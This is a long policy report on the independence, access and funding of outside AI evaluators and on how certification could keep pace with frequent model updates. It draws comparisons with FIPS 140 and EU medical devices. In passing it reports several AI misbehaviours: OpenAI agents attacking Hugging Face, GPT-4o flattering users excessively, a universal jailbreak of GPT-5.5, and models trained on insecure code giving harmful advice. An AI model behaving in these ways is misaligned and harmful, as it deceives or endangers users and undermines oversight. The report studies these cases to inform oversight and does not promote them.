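The sharpest criticism of AEF-1 comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. In a November 2026 blog post, he argued that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move back and forth. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he then called full of loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). In his hypothetical example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and founds an organisation to evaluate the company. Their father, an investor in the company, funds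 the new organisation through his charity. Halfway through the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a much better-paid job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

Bak-Coleman's strongest objection is about employment. One checklist question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman cites an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while working on METR's assessment of the company in autumn 2026. METR still recorded "No" on the employment question. He also cites a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist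 did not mention his old job.

The shortage of experts is a good reason to let former employees evaluate, but it doesn't justify leaving their past jobs off a disclosure form. *PNAS* can ask about competing interests from the past four years without rejecting everyone who has some, and the Forum could add the same question.

Another clause in AEF-1 partly addresses this criticism by requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which can naturally be read to include a job offer. METR did disclose the job talks, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source for them. But a general clause relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, and a specific question would most help the evaluators most likely to overlook one.

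Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't bar its competitors from doing so. An evaluator partly owned by Anthropic could test OpenAI as long as it disclosed the stake. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. No public information indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or shows whether it still holds the stake. The two main American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluation team could adopt a similar rule by letting members with ties to a competitor run tests but not write the conclusions.

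Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Excluding everyone with a friend at OpenAI would probably rule out much of the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says it has a narrower rule that bars anyone from evaluating an organisation in which they have a financial interest.

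Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters because a non-profit may depend on a donor as heavily as a commercial laboratory depends on a client. The Forum could require evaluators to name large donors and any stakes in AI companies that they know those donors hold. His last objection, about future access, raises a bigger problem. An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, and no form the evaluator fills in can remove that incentive, because the developer controls access.

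Some of Bak-Coleman's criticism is less fair. He compares AEF-1's 19 pages with the one-page conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, but AEF-1 also covers evaluators' working conditions, such as time and access. His examples prove that evaluators had conflicts of interest, but they don't prove that the conflicts changed any result.

### Evaluators inside the company

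After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several company leaders called for outsiders to work inside their laboratories. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a second workshop, published on 27 November, calls this embedded evaluation and defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents to assess systemic risks over an extended period. Like the deeper audits that AVERI proposes, this could reveal weaknesses that a test of a finished model would miss. But the evaluators would share an office for months with the people they assess, which makes their independence harder to ensure.

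More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026). The signatories want each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and no other significant business with the company. Evaluators should have full editorial control, the same access as the company's senior risk staff, and the right to speak directly to its board. They should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited and temporary redactions. They should also be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. The signatories include staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who would be paid or funded to do this work, so they have an interest in the proposal as well as experience of what goes wrong without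 it.

The first embedded partnership announced by any company did not obviously meet the first condition. In mid-September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Accenture evaluators who found a serious problem would be criticising a product that their colleagues were selling. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict.

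Other arrangements, including a pilot at OpenAI that began before the Accenture partnership, involve specialist evaluators. Their terms vary a great deal:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher from each | Six people for four months | Six people |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
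| What they can publish | A broad summary | Two reports with their own conclusions | Their own assessments of risks, incidents and practices |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose this independently | OpenAI can redact confidential material, and Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions | Anthropic can ask for removals in set categories, and METR can say publicly whether it agrees |

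The terms in the first column come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, which adds that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch story about Anthropic's arrangement. METR's researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

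Anthropic's top tier is less independent than the inspectors it is compared to, whom banking regulators station permanently in large banks. A bank can't remove those inspectors, because they work for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR's researchers are on site at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic also decides who qualifies for each of the three tiers, even though it is the company being assessed.

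### What OpenAI promised and what it offered

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing the access as deep and including model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and monitoring records. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

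Critics compared the terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also gives protection against blind spots as a reason for outside assessment.

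OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Assessors can also ask the company for a formal statement about something they learned informally. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. These terms reasonably protect Apollo's reputation, but they do less for an employee with something awkward to report, who depends on the company approving the conversation.

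The other three assignments are narrower. The blogger thezvi lists their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's own safety tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed. None of the four will primarily check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which an auditor under the White House Accord would presumably have to do.

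All four may still produce valuable work. But "embedded" now describes both spending six weeks with a selection of safety tests and having a desk beside Anthropic's risk team, so an official can't use the word alone to judge how much to trust a report.

The AI Office is due to address this in an online workshop in January 2027. It has asked for proposals and will choose participants from those who submit them. It points applicants to the Forum's letter and to Apollo's published principles as illustrations of what a proposal could cover, and to a white paper by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, as an example of the approach. Its questions include:

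- whether embedded evaluators need extra qualifications, how confidential work could count towards their record, and whether a regulator should grade them publicly;
- how long they should stay, whether they should see training data, incident records and unreleased models, and who should settle disputes about scope;
- when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should mark what is missing and whether it affects the conclusions;
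- whether individual evaluators should rotate, or wait for a period before changing employer.

A waiting period would address Bak-Coleman's complaint about job offers more directly than AEF-1 does, because it would reduce the value of an offer made during an evaluation. It would also make evaluation a less attractive career in a field that is already short of people.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

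Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to the Journal's article, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

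The researchers call this a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department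 to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, KJZZ, 2026) that all three fired employees had violated its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

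The public statements don't settle which account is right. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and may have legal reasons not to publish the details. But an employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR has a reason to say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. In its letter, the Forum asks for evaluators to be protected from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. A written rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would protect both the company and its employees by making clear which disclosures are allowed.

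Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to distance itself from METR. OpenAI did choose METR again six weeks later, but for a narrower job than METR wanted.

### Independence without fees

METR is the best case for studying whether money is the main threat to a tester's independence. It lives on donations and accepts no compensation for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. That policy would also cover its review of the Hugging Face attack. But METR takes free model access and computing from the companies, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It has written that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies.

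The evidence that METR has resisted the incentive is fairly good. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review which found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised Anthropic, for example, for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. Anthropic continued to work with METR. By August it was giving METR internal data for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and METR then joined Anthropic's top tier of evaluators.

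This example involves only one evaluator and one developer, and METR is so well known that Anthropic would have attracted criticism for dropping it. A small laboratory that published an equally harsh review might not hear from the company again, and nobody outside would notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Forum's letter, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

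Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that most informed the conclusions about risk in METR's study of the company, according to a METR statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up AI development too. This is a serious reason, but readers then have to take the conclusion largely on trust, so METR's disclosures about job talks and friendships matter more.

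Publicly funded testers can also lack the access they need. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final safeguards before release, so even its independent, expert staff could not determine whether the fix worked.

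### Who should pay, and who should choose

The cases above suggest that a tester's independence depends at least as much on who chooses the tester and who controls access to the model as on who pays, although debate often centres on payment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Pressure on the tester that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The provider pays | The provider | Losing the fee, the next contract and the access |
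| Donors pay | The provider, by invitation | Losing the access, or upsetting donors who own AI shares |
| Companies pay into a common fund | The fund's managers | Losing the access, or upsetting the companies that supply the fund |
| The government pays | A public body | Political pressure, and losing the access if developers cooperate voluntarily |
| A regulator assigns the tester and the provider pays | The regulator | Little from the provider, but the regulator must choose well |

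Provider payment already exists, and it grows with demand, whereas donations may not. Most of the rules discussed so far, including the AI Office's planned scores, are meant to make it safer without replacing it.

If developers paid for testing through a common fund, a developer unhappy with a report could not withhold the laboratory's payment. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. But the Forum is the developers' own association, so the fund would need independent managers and compulsory contributions. If six companies paid equal shares voluntarily, any one could leave and cut the budget by a sixth.

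Government funding works best where testing involves secrets that a private laboratory should not hold. Its weakness is that it exposes testers to political pressure. For example, the NIST centre was reportedly told to stop publishing assessments of models.

Having a regulator assign the tester goes furthest towards independence from the provider, and the European Commission can already do this for its own evaluations under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Act itself mentions only interfaces for sending a model queries and further technical means such as source code, but the Commission's implementing act also lets it demand employee-level access. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this when the implementing act was a draft, partly because it would limit long legal battles over the Commission's powers. An assigned tester with that access would depend on the Commission rather than on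 the provider's goodwill. Commission officials would have to know which testing laboratories were good, and the AI Office's scores could help them.

The best evidence for assigning testers comes from outside AI. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited also reduced their pollution. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from assignment alone. Pollution measurements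 are also much easier to repeat than tests of an AI agent.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on ordinary AI products. Suppose a regulator recruited 80 chatbot firms and had each plant the same flaw, so that the chatbot gave out another customer's address if someone asked in Polish. Half the firms would hire their own tester, and the regulator would assign one to the rest. Judges who didn't know who had chosen the tester would check whether each report mentioned the flaw and how plainly. If assigned testers reported it 80% of the time and hired testers 50%, 40 firms in each group would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group, with testers paid from a common fund but chosen by the firm, would help separate the effect of payment from the effect of choice.

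No such experiment is possible with the handful of companies that build the most capable models. The nearest substitute would be a public record of access. Evaluators could publish how many days they had, which versions they saw and which requests the company refused, as SecureBio has begun to do. After a few years of such records, researchers could check whether the evaluators who wrote the harshest reports got less time with the next model.

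## Whether certification can keep pace with changing models

Even an independent tester with plenty of access reports on only one version of a product, and AI companies change their products often. If a chatbot's certificate takes a year to obtain and the firm replaces the language model inside it every few months, the certificate will always describe a chatbot that customers no longer use. Critics of certification consider this objection decisive. Supporters reply that governments already rely on paid testers for products that change, such as encryption software and medical devices. Authorities act on the test results in both fields, but manufacturers have had to wait a long time for those results.

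### How encryption products get their certificates

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use a cryptographic module that meets Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140). A module is the part of a product that encrypts data and holds the secret keys, such as a chip in a disk drive or a code library in a phone. NIST and Canada's cyber security centre jointly check modules.

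A company that wants to sell encrypted disk drives to a federal department hires and pays a commercial laboratory to test them. The laboratory must be accredited for this kind of testing by NVLAP, NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. In *FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 Certificates*, one such laboratory, atsec, lists 362 implementations it has tested.

The drive's encryption algorithms need their own certificates. The tester gives each algorithm a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. According to NIST, these certificates alone are not enough for a product to meet the standard. The laboratory also checks how the module stores and erases keys, who can operate it and, at the higher security levels, whether someone could break it open.

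The laboratory then sends its report to NIST and the Canadian centre. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the laboratory must pay NIST a fee before the review can start, and the report then waits until a reviewer is available. Reviewers send comments, the laboratory and the company address them, and NIST issues the certificate.

Private laboratories do the testing and government officials make the decision. No public body yet recognises AI tests this strongly. The company chooses and pays its laboratory, which could encourage leniency, but the laboratory must follow detailed test requirements and knows that an official will read its report.

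### Eleven months in a queue

The sec-certs project, which tracks security certificates, records how long modules spend at each stage. The table combines its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module with the one for an Intel module. Both modules finished in 2026.

| Stage | Amazon module | Intel module |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a review to start | 329 days | 250 days |
| Review | 25 days | 50 days |
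| Laboratory deals with comments | 9 days | 40 days |
| Officials check the answers | 14 days | 1 day |
| Total | 377 days | 341 days |

The Amazon module spent 87% of its time waiting, and the checking took only about seven weeks. Some of the wait may have been because the laboratory was slow to pay the fee. The preparation and laboratory work before this stage take even longer. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000.

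The queue has been worse. NIST began accepting modules for the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, and only 19 had completed validation by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST responded by issuing interim certificates, valid for two years instead of five, to modules already in the queue. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* describes these certificates as offering reduced assurance because NIST reviewed the modules less rigorously. An AI certifier with a long queue would also be tempted to issue certificates after less rigorous reviews.

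In October 2025, Lawlor (2025), of a testing laboratory, predicted in slides that the queue would be six months long by the end of that year and gone by the middle of 2026. The queue has shortened but not disappeared. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* listed 205 modules in the middle of August 2026, and NIST's list had 181 on 26 November. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, announced that his company's module had gone to NIST on 19 May. Six months later, officials were checking the answers to their comments, a stage Amazon's module had not reached in the same time.

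### Patches and retired certificates

A FIPS certificate applies to particular versions of a module. NIST's *Module Validation Lists* notes that one entry can cover several versions, but Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide by a security software company, tells buyers to match the certificate to the exact software or firmware they run, not just the product family. If the disk-drive company fixes a security hole, the department may therefore have to choose between a certified drive with a known hole and a safer drive without a certificate.

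NIST reduces the problem by offering shorter certification routes for changed modules. Under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, a laboratory could test mainly the changes if an update affected less than 30% of a module's security-relevant features. In 2018 NIST opened this route to modules with lapsed certificates, whatever their age.

Certificates also lapse when the standard changes. On 21 September 2026 NIST moved all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list. NIST says agencies can keep using the modules in existing systems, but Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, explains that companies can no longer use the old certificates to support new federal purchases. The change in status did not make the modules less secure. In late November NIST had 771 certificates on its active list.

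The retirement of FIPS 140-2 was orderly because the standard had lasted so long. It dates from 2001 and its successor from 2019, so companies had seven years to move. SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned, lasted about 18 months. An AI certification scheme would have to replace its tests far more often than NIST replaces FIPS 140, and each replacement would leave some certificates based on retired tests.

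### Medical devices and the extended deadlines

The EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021. It required new certificates for many devices already on sale, and notified bodies had to apply for new designations before they could issue those certificates. *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), by the notified bodies' own association, Team-NB, reports 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022, 42 in 2023 and 50 in 2024.

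Manufacturers' old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In 2023 lawmakers extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others, if the manufacturer applied to a notified body in time. Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR* warned that manufacturers still urgently needed to hire a notified body.

Progress since then has been slow. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveyed all 52 notified bodies for medical devices and counted 31,101 applications and 17,161 certificates by the end of 2025. Some applications concern changes to existing certificates, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but other answers also suggest a backlog. At 22 of the 52 bodies, fewer than a quarter of the clients with old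 certificates had finished moving their devices to the new rules, and none of the 52 reported that all their clients had.

According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract to issue a certificate covering both the manufacturer's quality system and its product, and 29% took 19 to 24 months. Manufacturers were responsible for 58% of that time on average, so hiring more assessors would have shortened less than half of the process. Notified bodies most often refused applications for being incomplete (39%) or outside their designated scope (26%).

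Companies that make CV-screening software or stadium cameras have much less experience compiling technical files than pacemaker manufacturers, so their applications will probably be incomplete more often. More applications could also go to the wrong body, because the Omnibus codes limit what each body may assess. However, 48 of the 52 device bodies were taking new clients at the end of 2025, which suggests that a shortage of assessors eventually eases. The AI Act's own notified bodies are still being designated.

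Slow certification can also limit what people can buy. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission, which found that more than half of medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules. Some of the withdrawn devices may have been poor. But an AI company in the same position could also update its product less often, leaving users with the old version's faults for longer.

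### A new model every few months

Only about four months separated Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. A firm that built a product on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its release in December 2025, and signed with a certifier that month, would receive its certificate between January and June 2027 if the certifier took as long as most medical-device bodies do. OpenAI has already produced GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra since GPT-5.2.

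Even a much faster certifier would struggle to keep up with model changes. If a chatbot firm changes its language model every four months and each assessment takes four weeks, the firm must either delay every update by four weeks or sell an uncertified version for nearly a quarter of the time.

A certification body may not know that a model has changed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and found that it had started flattering users excessively. The company withdrew the update within days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a certificate that identified it only by name would still have appeared valid.

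Firms that build on a model can reduce this risk by licensing a dated version, which the developer promises not to change. A certificate for the chatbot could name that version, as a FIPS certificate does. This works only until the developer retires the version, and the firm can't control when that happens. The firm can also change the chatbot without changing the model, for example by editing its written instructions or loosening its filter. One new sentence in the instructions could make the chatbot much more likely to reveal addresses.

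### What the AI Act counts as a new system

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the duty applies even if the current user keeps using the modified system.

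CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies these rules to hiring software in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In its example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and has it analyse candidates' videos. Unless the first assessment covered these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the new system and take on a provider's duties.

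CERRE finds other cases much less clear:

| Change | Why it might matter |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its jobs, not just entry-level ones | The system affects more people, though nobody has altered it |
| Staff retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications | Its accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
| Staff change the scoring weights through the seller's own settings page | The shortlist changes, but the code doesn't |
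| The seller replaces the general-purpose model inside it | Accuracy may change significantly |

The last change is probably the most common. If the seller anticipated the replacement and evaluated its effects in its first assessment, the existing certificate or declaration can remain valid.

The exemption for systems that keep learning after sale, such as CV-screening software that adjusts as employers accept or reject its suggestions, also depends on what the provider planned in advance. A useful plan would set limits, such as keeping the rate of wrongly rejected qualified applicants below 10% for both men and women. A plan that said only "the system will improve with use" should not count, because it doesn't specify which changes are allowed.

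This gives providers a reason to make their plans as broad as an assessor will accept. CERRE calls it a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment saves work later. Under internal control, the CV-screening company also judges its own plan and decides whether an update falls outside it. A notified body assessing the stadium cameras could at least refuse a vague plan.

A change to one AI system can cause problems in another that nobody has modified. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and a second to set alarms on the ward afterwards. The first system's provider updates it within its approved plan, and the risk scores shift. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may miss a patient who is getting worse, even though neither company has made a substantial modification.

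Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The draft would treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Applying the same approach to modifications would help the hospital, but would raise the question of which company has to pay for the new assessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

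General-purpose models have no certificate to renew, and the Code of Practice's "similarly safe" exemption lets some new versions go without an outside test.

### Keeping a certificate current

One proposal is to certify the developer's process instead of each version of its product. The chatbot firm would show an auditor how it tests updates and who can stop a release, and the certificate would stay valid when the model changes. Medical-device law combines process and product certification. By the end of 2025, notified bodies had issued 11,359 quality-system certificates and 5,802 product certificates. A process certificate is the easiest kind to keep current, but like any management-system certificate, it doesn't cover what the product does. Customers would therefore probably discover a bad update before the auditor did.

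Another approach is to test only what changed. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, a company that modifies a product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification didn't affect. This works well for a disk drive with a new casing, because an engineer can explain why the casing doesn't affect the encryption. It also works for some parts of a chatbot. If the firm changes only the colour of the chat window, nobody needs to send the 1,000 attack prompts again.

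The effects of changing the model itself are harder to isolate. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that they also began giving harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. A tester who had checked only the models' coding would have missed the harmful advice. For a new or retrained model, it is safer to repeat every test that is practical to repeat.

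Many tests take little staff time, because a computer can send a fixed set of prompts to a chatbot overnight and another model can score the replies, with people checking a sample. But 1,000 prompts are too few to show reliably that an update has made a chatbot less safe. If the true rate of unsafe replies doubled from 1.2% to 2.4%, a tester who drew 1,000 new prompts at random for each version would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance would require about 1,900 prompts per version.

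Continuous monitoring would replace some of this testing with evidence from real use. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. A certifier could require the chatbot firm to review a random sample of conversations every week and report any rise in unsafe replies. Real customers ask things that no tester thought of, and the sample would also reveal unannounced changes to the model. But the firm holds the records, so an outsider would need the right to draw the sample. Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun, so it can't replace tests for the rarest and worst risks.

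Certificates could also expire sooner. AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents last one year, while those under the AI Act last up to four or five. Renewing certificates more often takes more assessors. If NIST's 771 active certificates all last five years, NIST has to renew about 154 a year. If they lasted four months, as a leading AI model does, it would have to renew about 2,300, or 15 times as many. An expiry date therefore works best as a backstop, with an automated test whenever the model changes.

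A workable scheme for ordinary products would probably combine these answers. The certificate would name a version and set limits on how far its measured behaviour could change. The firm would rerun the published test after every update and send the certifier the results. The certifier would review only results outside the limits, plus a random sample of the rest, and suspend the certificate of any firm that hid an update. Experience with FIPS suggests this is feasible if someone funds enough reviewers, since most of the delay there came before review began.

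### Known answers

Cryptography still has an advantage that AI testing can't gain through better organisation. For a given key and block of data, a standard encryption algorithm has exactly one correct output. If a single bit is wrong, the module has failed, and any two competent laboratories will agree that it has. This also makes updates easy to check. The laboratory runs the old inputs through the new version, and if the outputs match, the encryption still works.

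A language model has no such list of correct answers. A customer's refund request could receive thousands of acceptable replies and thousands of bad ones, so someone has to judge each reply. A new model will word almost every reply differently, and comparing it with the old version doesn't show which differences matter. Test results also prove less, because engineers understand encryption algorithms well enough to infer from a modest number of correct outputs that the rest will be correct, but nobody understands a language model well enough to infer this from 1,000 prompts. On this view, AI certifiers could copy every step of NIST's programme and their certificates would still be less credible than NIST's.

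This is a strong argument against treating FIPS 140 as proof that AI certification will work, but a FIPS certificate depends less on known answers than it implies. The laboratory also judges how the module handles keys and operators, and some functions have no single correct output, such as key generation, which should produce a different key each time. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips from the manufacturer Infineon, including some with FIPS 140-2 certificates, had for years generated keys that an attacker could work out. Governments kept the programme because an imperfect check was better than none.

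Medical devices are closer to AI in this respect, because the same pacemaker may suit one patient and not another. Assessors therefore rely on clinical evidence about groups of people and accept some uncertainty. That evidence takes time to gather, which is workable because manufacturers sell a design for years. Medical device certification is a better model for judging uncertain outcomes, but a slower one.

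The lag between model updates and certification may be tolerable for shop chatbots, because their failures are frequent enough to count and a computer can repeat the test after each update. The lag is much harder to close for the most capable models, because the informative tests need people. Developers had released newer models before Hong and colleagues published the results of their eight-week biology trial. If a regulator required a trial of that length before each release, it would take up about half of the four months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, not counting the time needed to analyse the results.

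## Whether a test accepted in one jurisdiction counts in another

A developer releasing a model in the United States and Europe at the same time would like to pay for only one round of outside tests. Suppose a laboratory in California runs the 50 simulated break-ins and the model succeeds in nine. The developer might want officials in Washington and Brussels to accept the laboratory's method, its result, or a certificate stating that the model met a requirement. Governments already share some methods, and the AI Office can consider a result from anywhere as evidence, but no American body can yet issue a certificate under the EU's AI Act.

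### Shared methods

Much of the work on shared methods takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to call itself a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In July 2026 the network published *Best Practice*, its guidance for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2 and refers in a footnote to the EU's Code of Practice, which requires evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect what happens outside the test.

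The members recommend scoring every model's answers in the same way. Evaluators may adapt the prompts to each model to find out the most it can do, but they should adapt them on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, the members suggest using a handful of questions for a first look, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A laboratory with 100 refund questions might use 5, 70 and 25. If the shops' chatbot answered 80% of the last 25 correctly, the 95% interval would run from about 64% to 96%, roughly twice as wide as with all 100. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and note that the number of questions usually matters more, so this laboratory should write more questions.

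The guidance covers only automated tests of models. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It therefore does not cover the 1,000 attack prompts or the 50 break-ins, which test an agent. Laboratories in Virginia and Vienna could use it to run the same biology test, but their governments would still have to decide separately what score is dangerous. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the members' next work.

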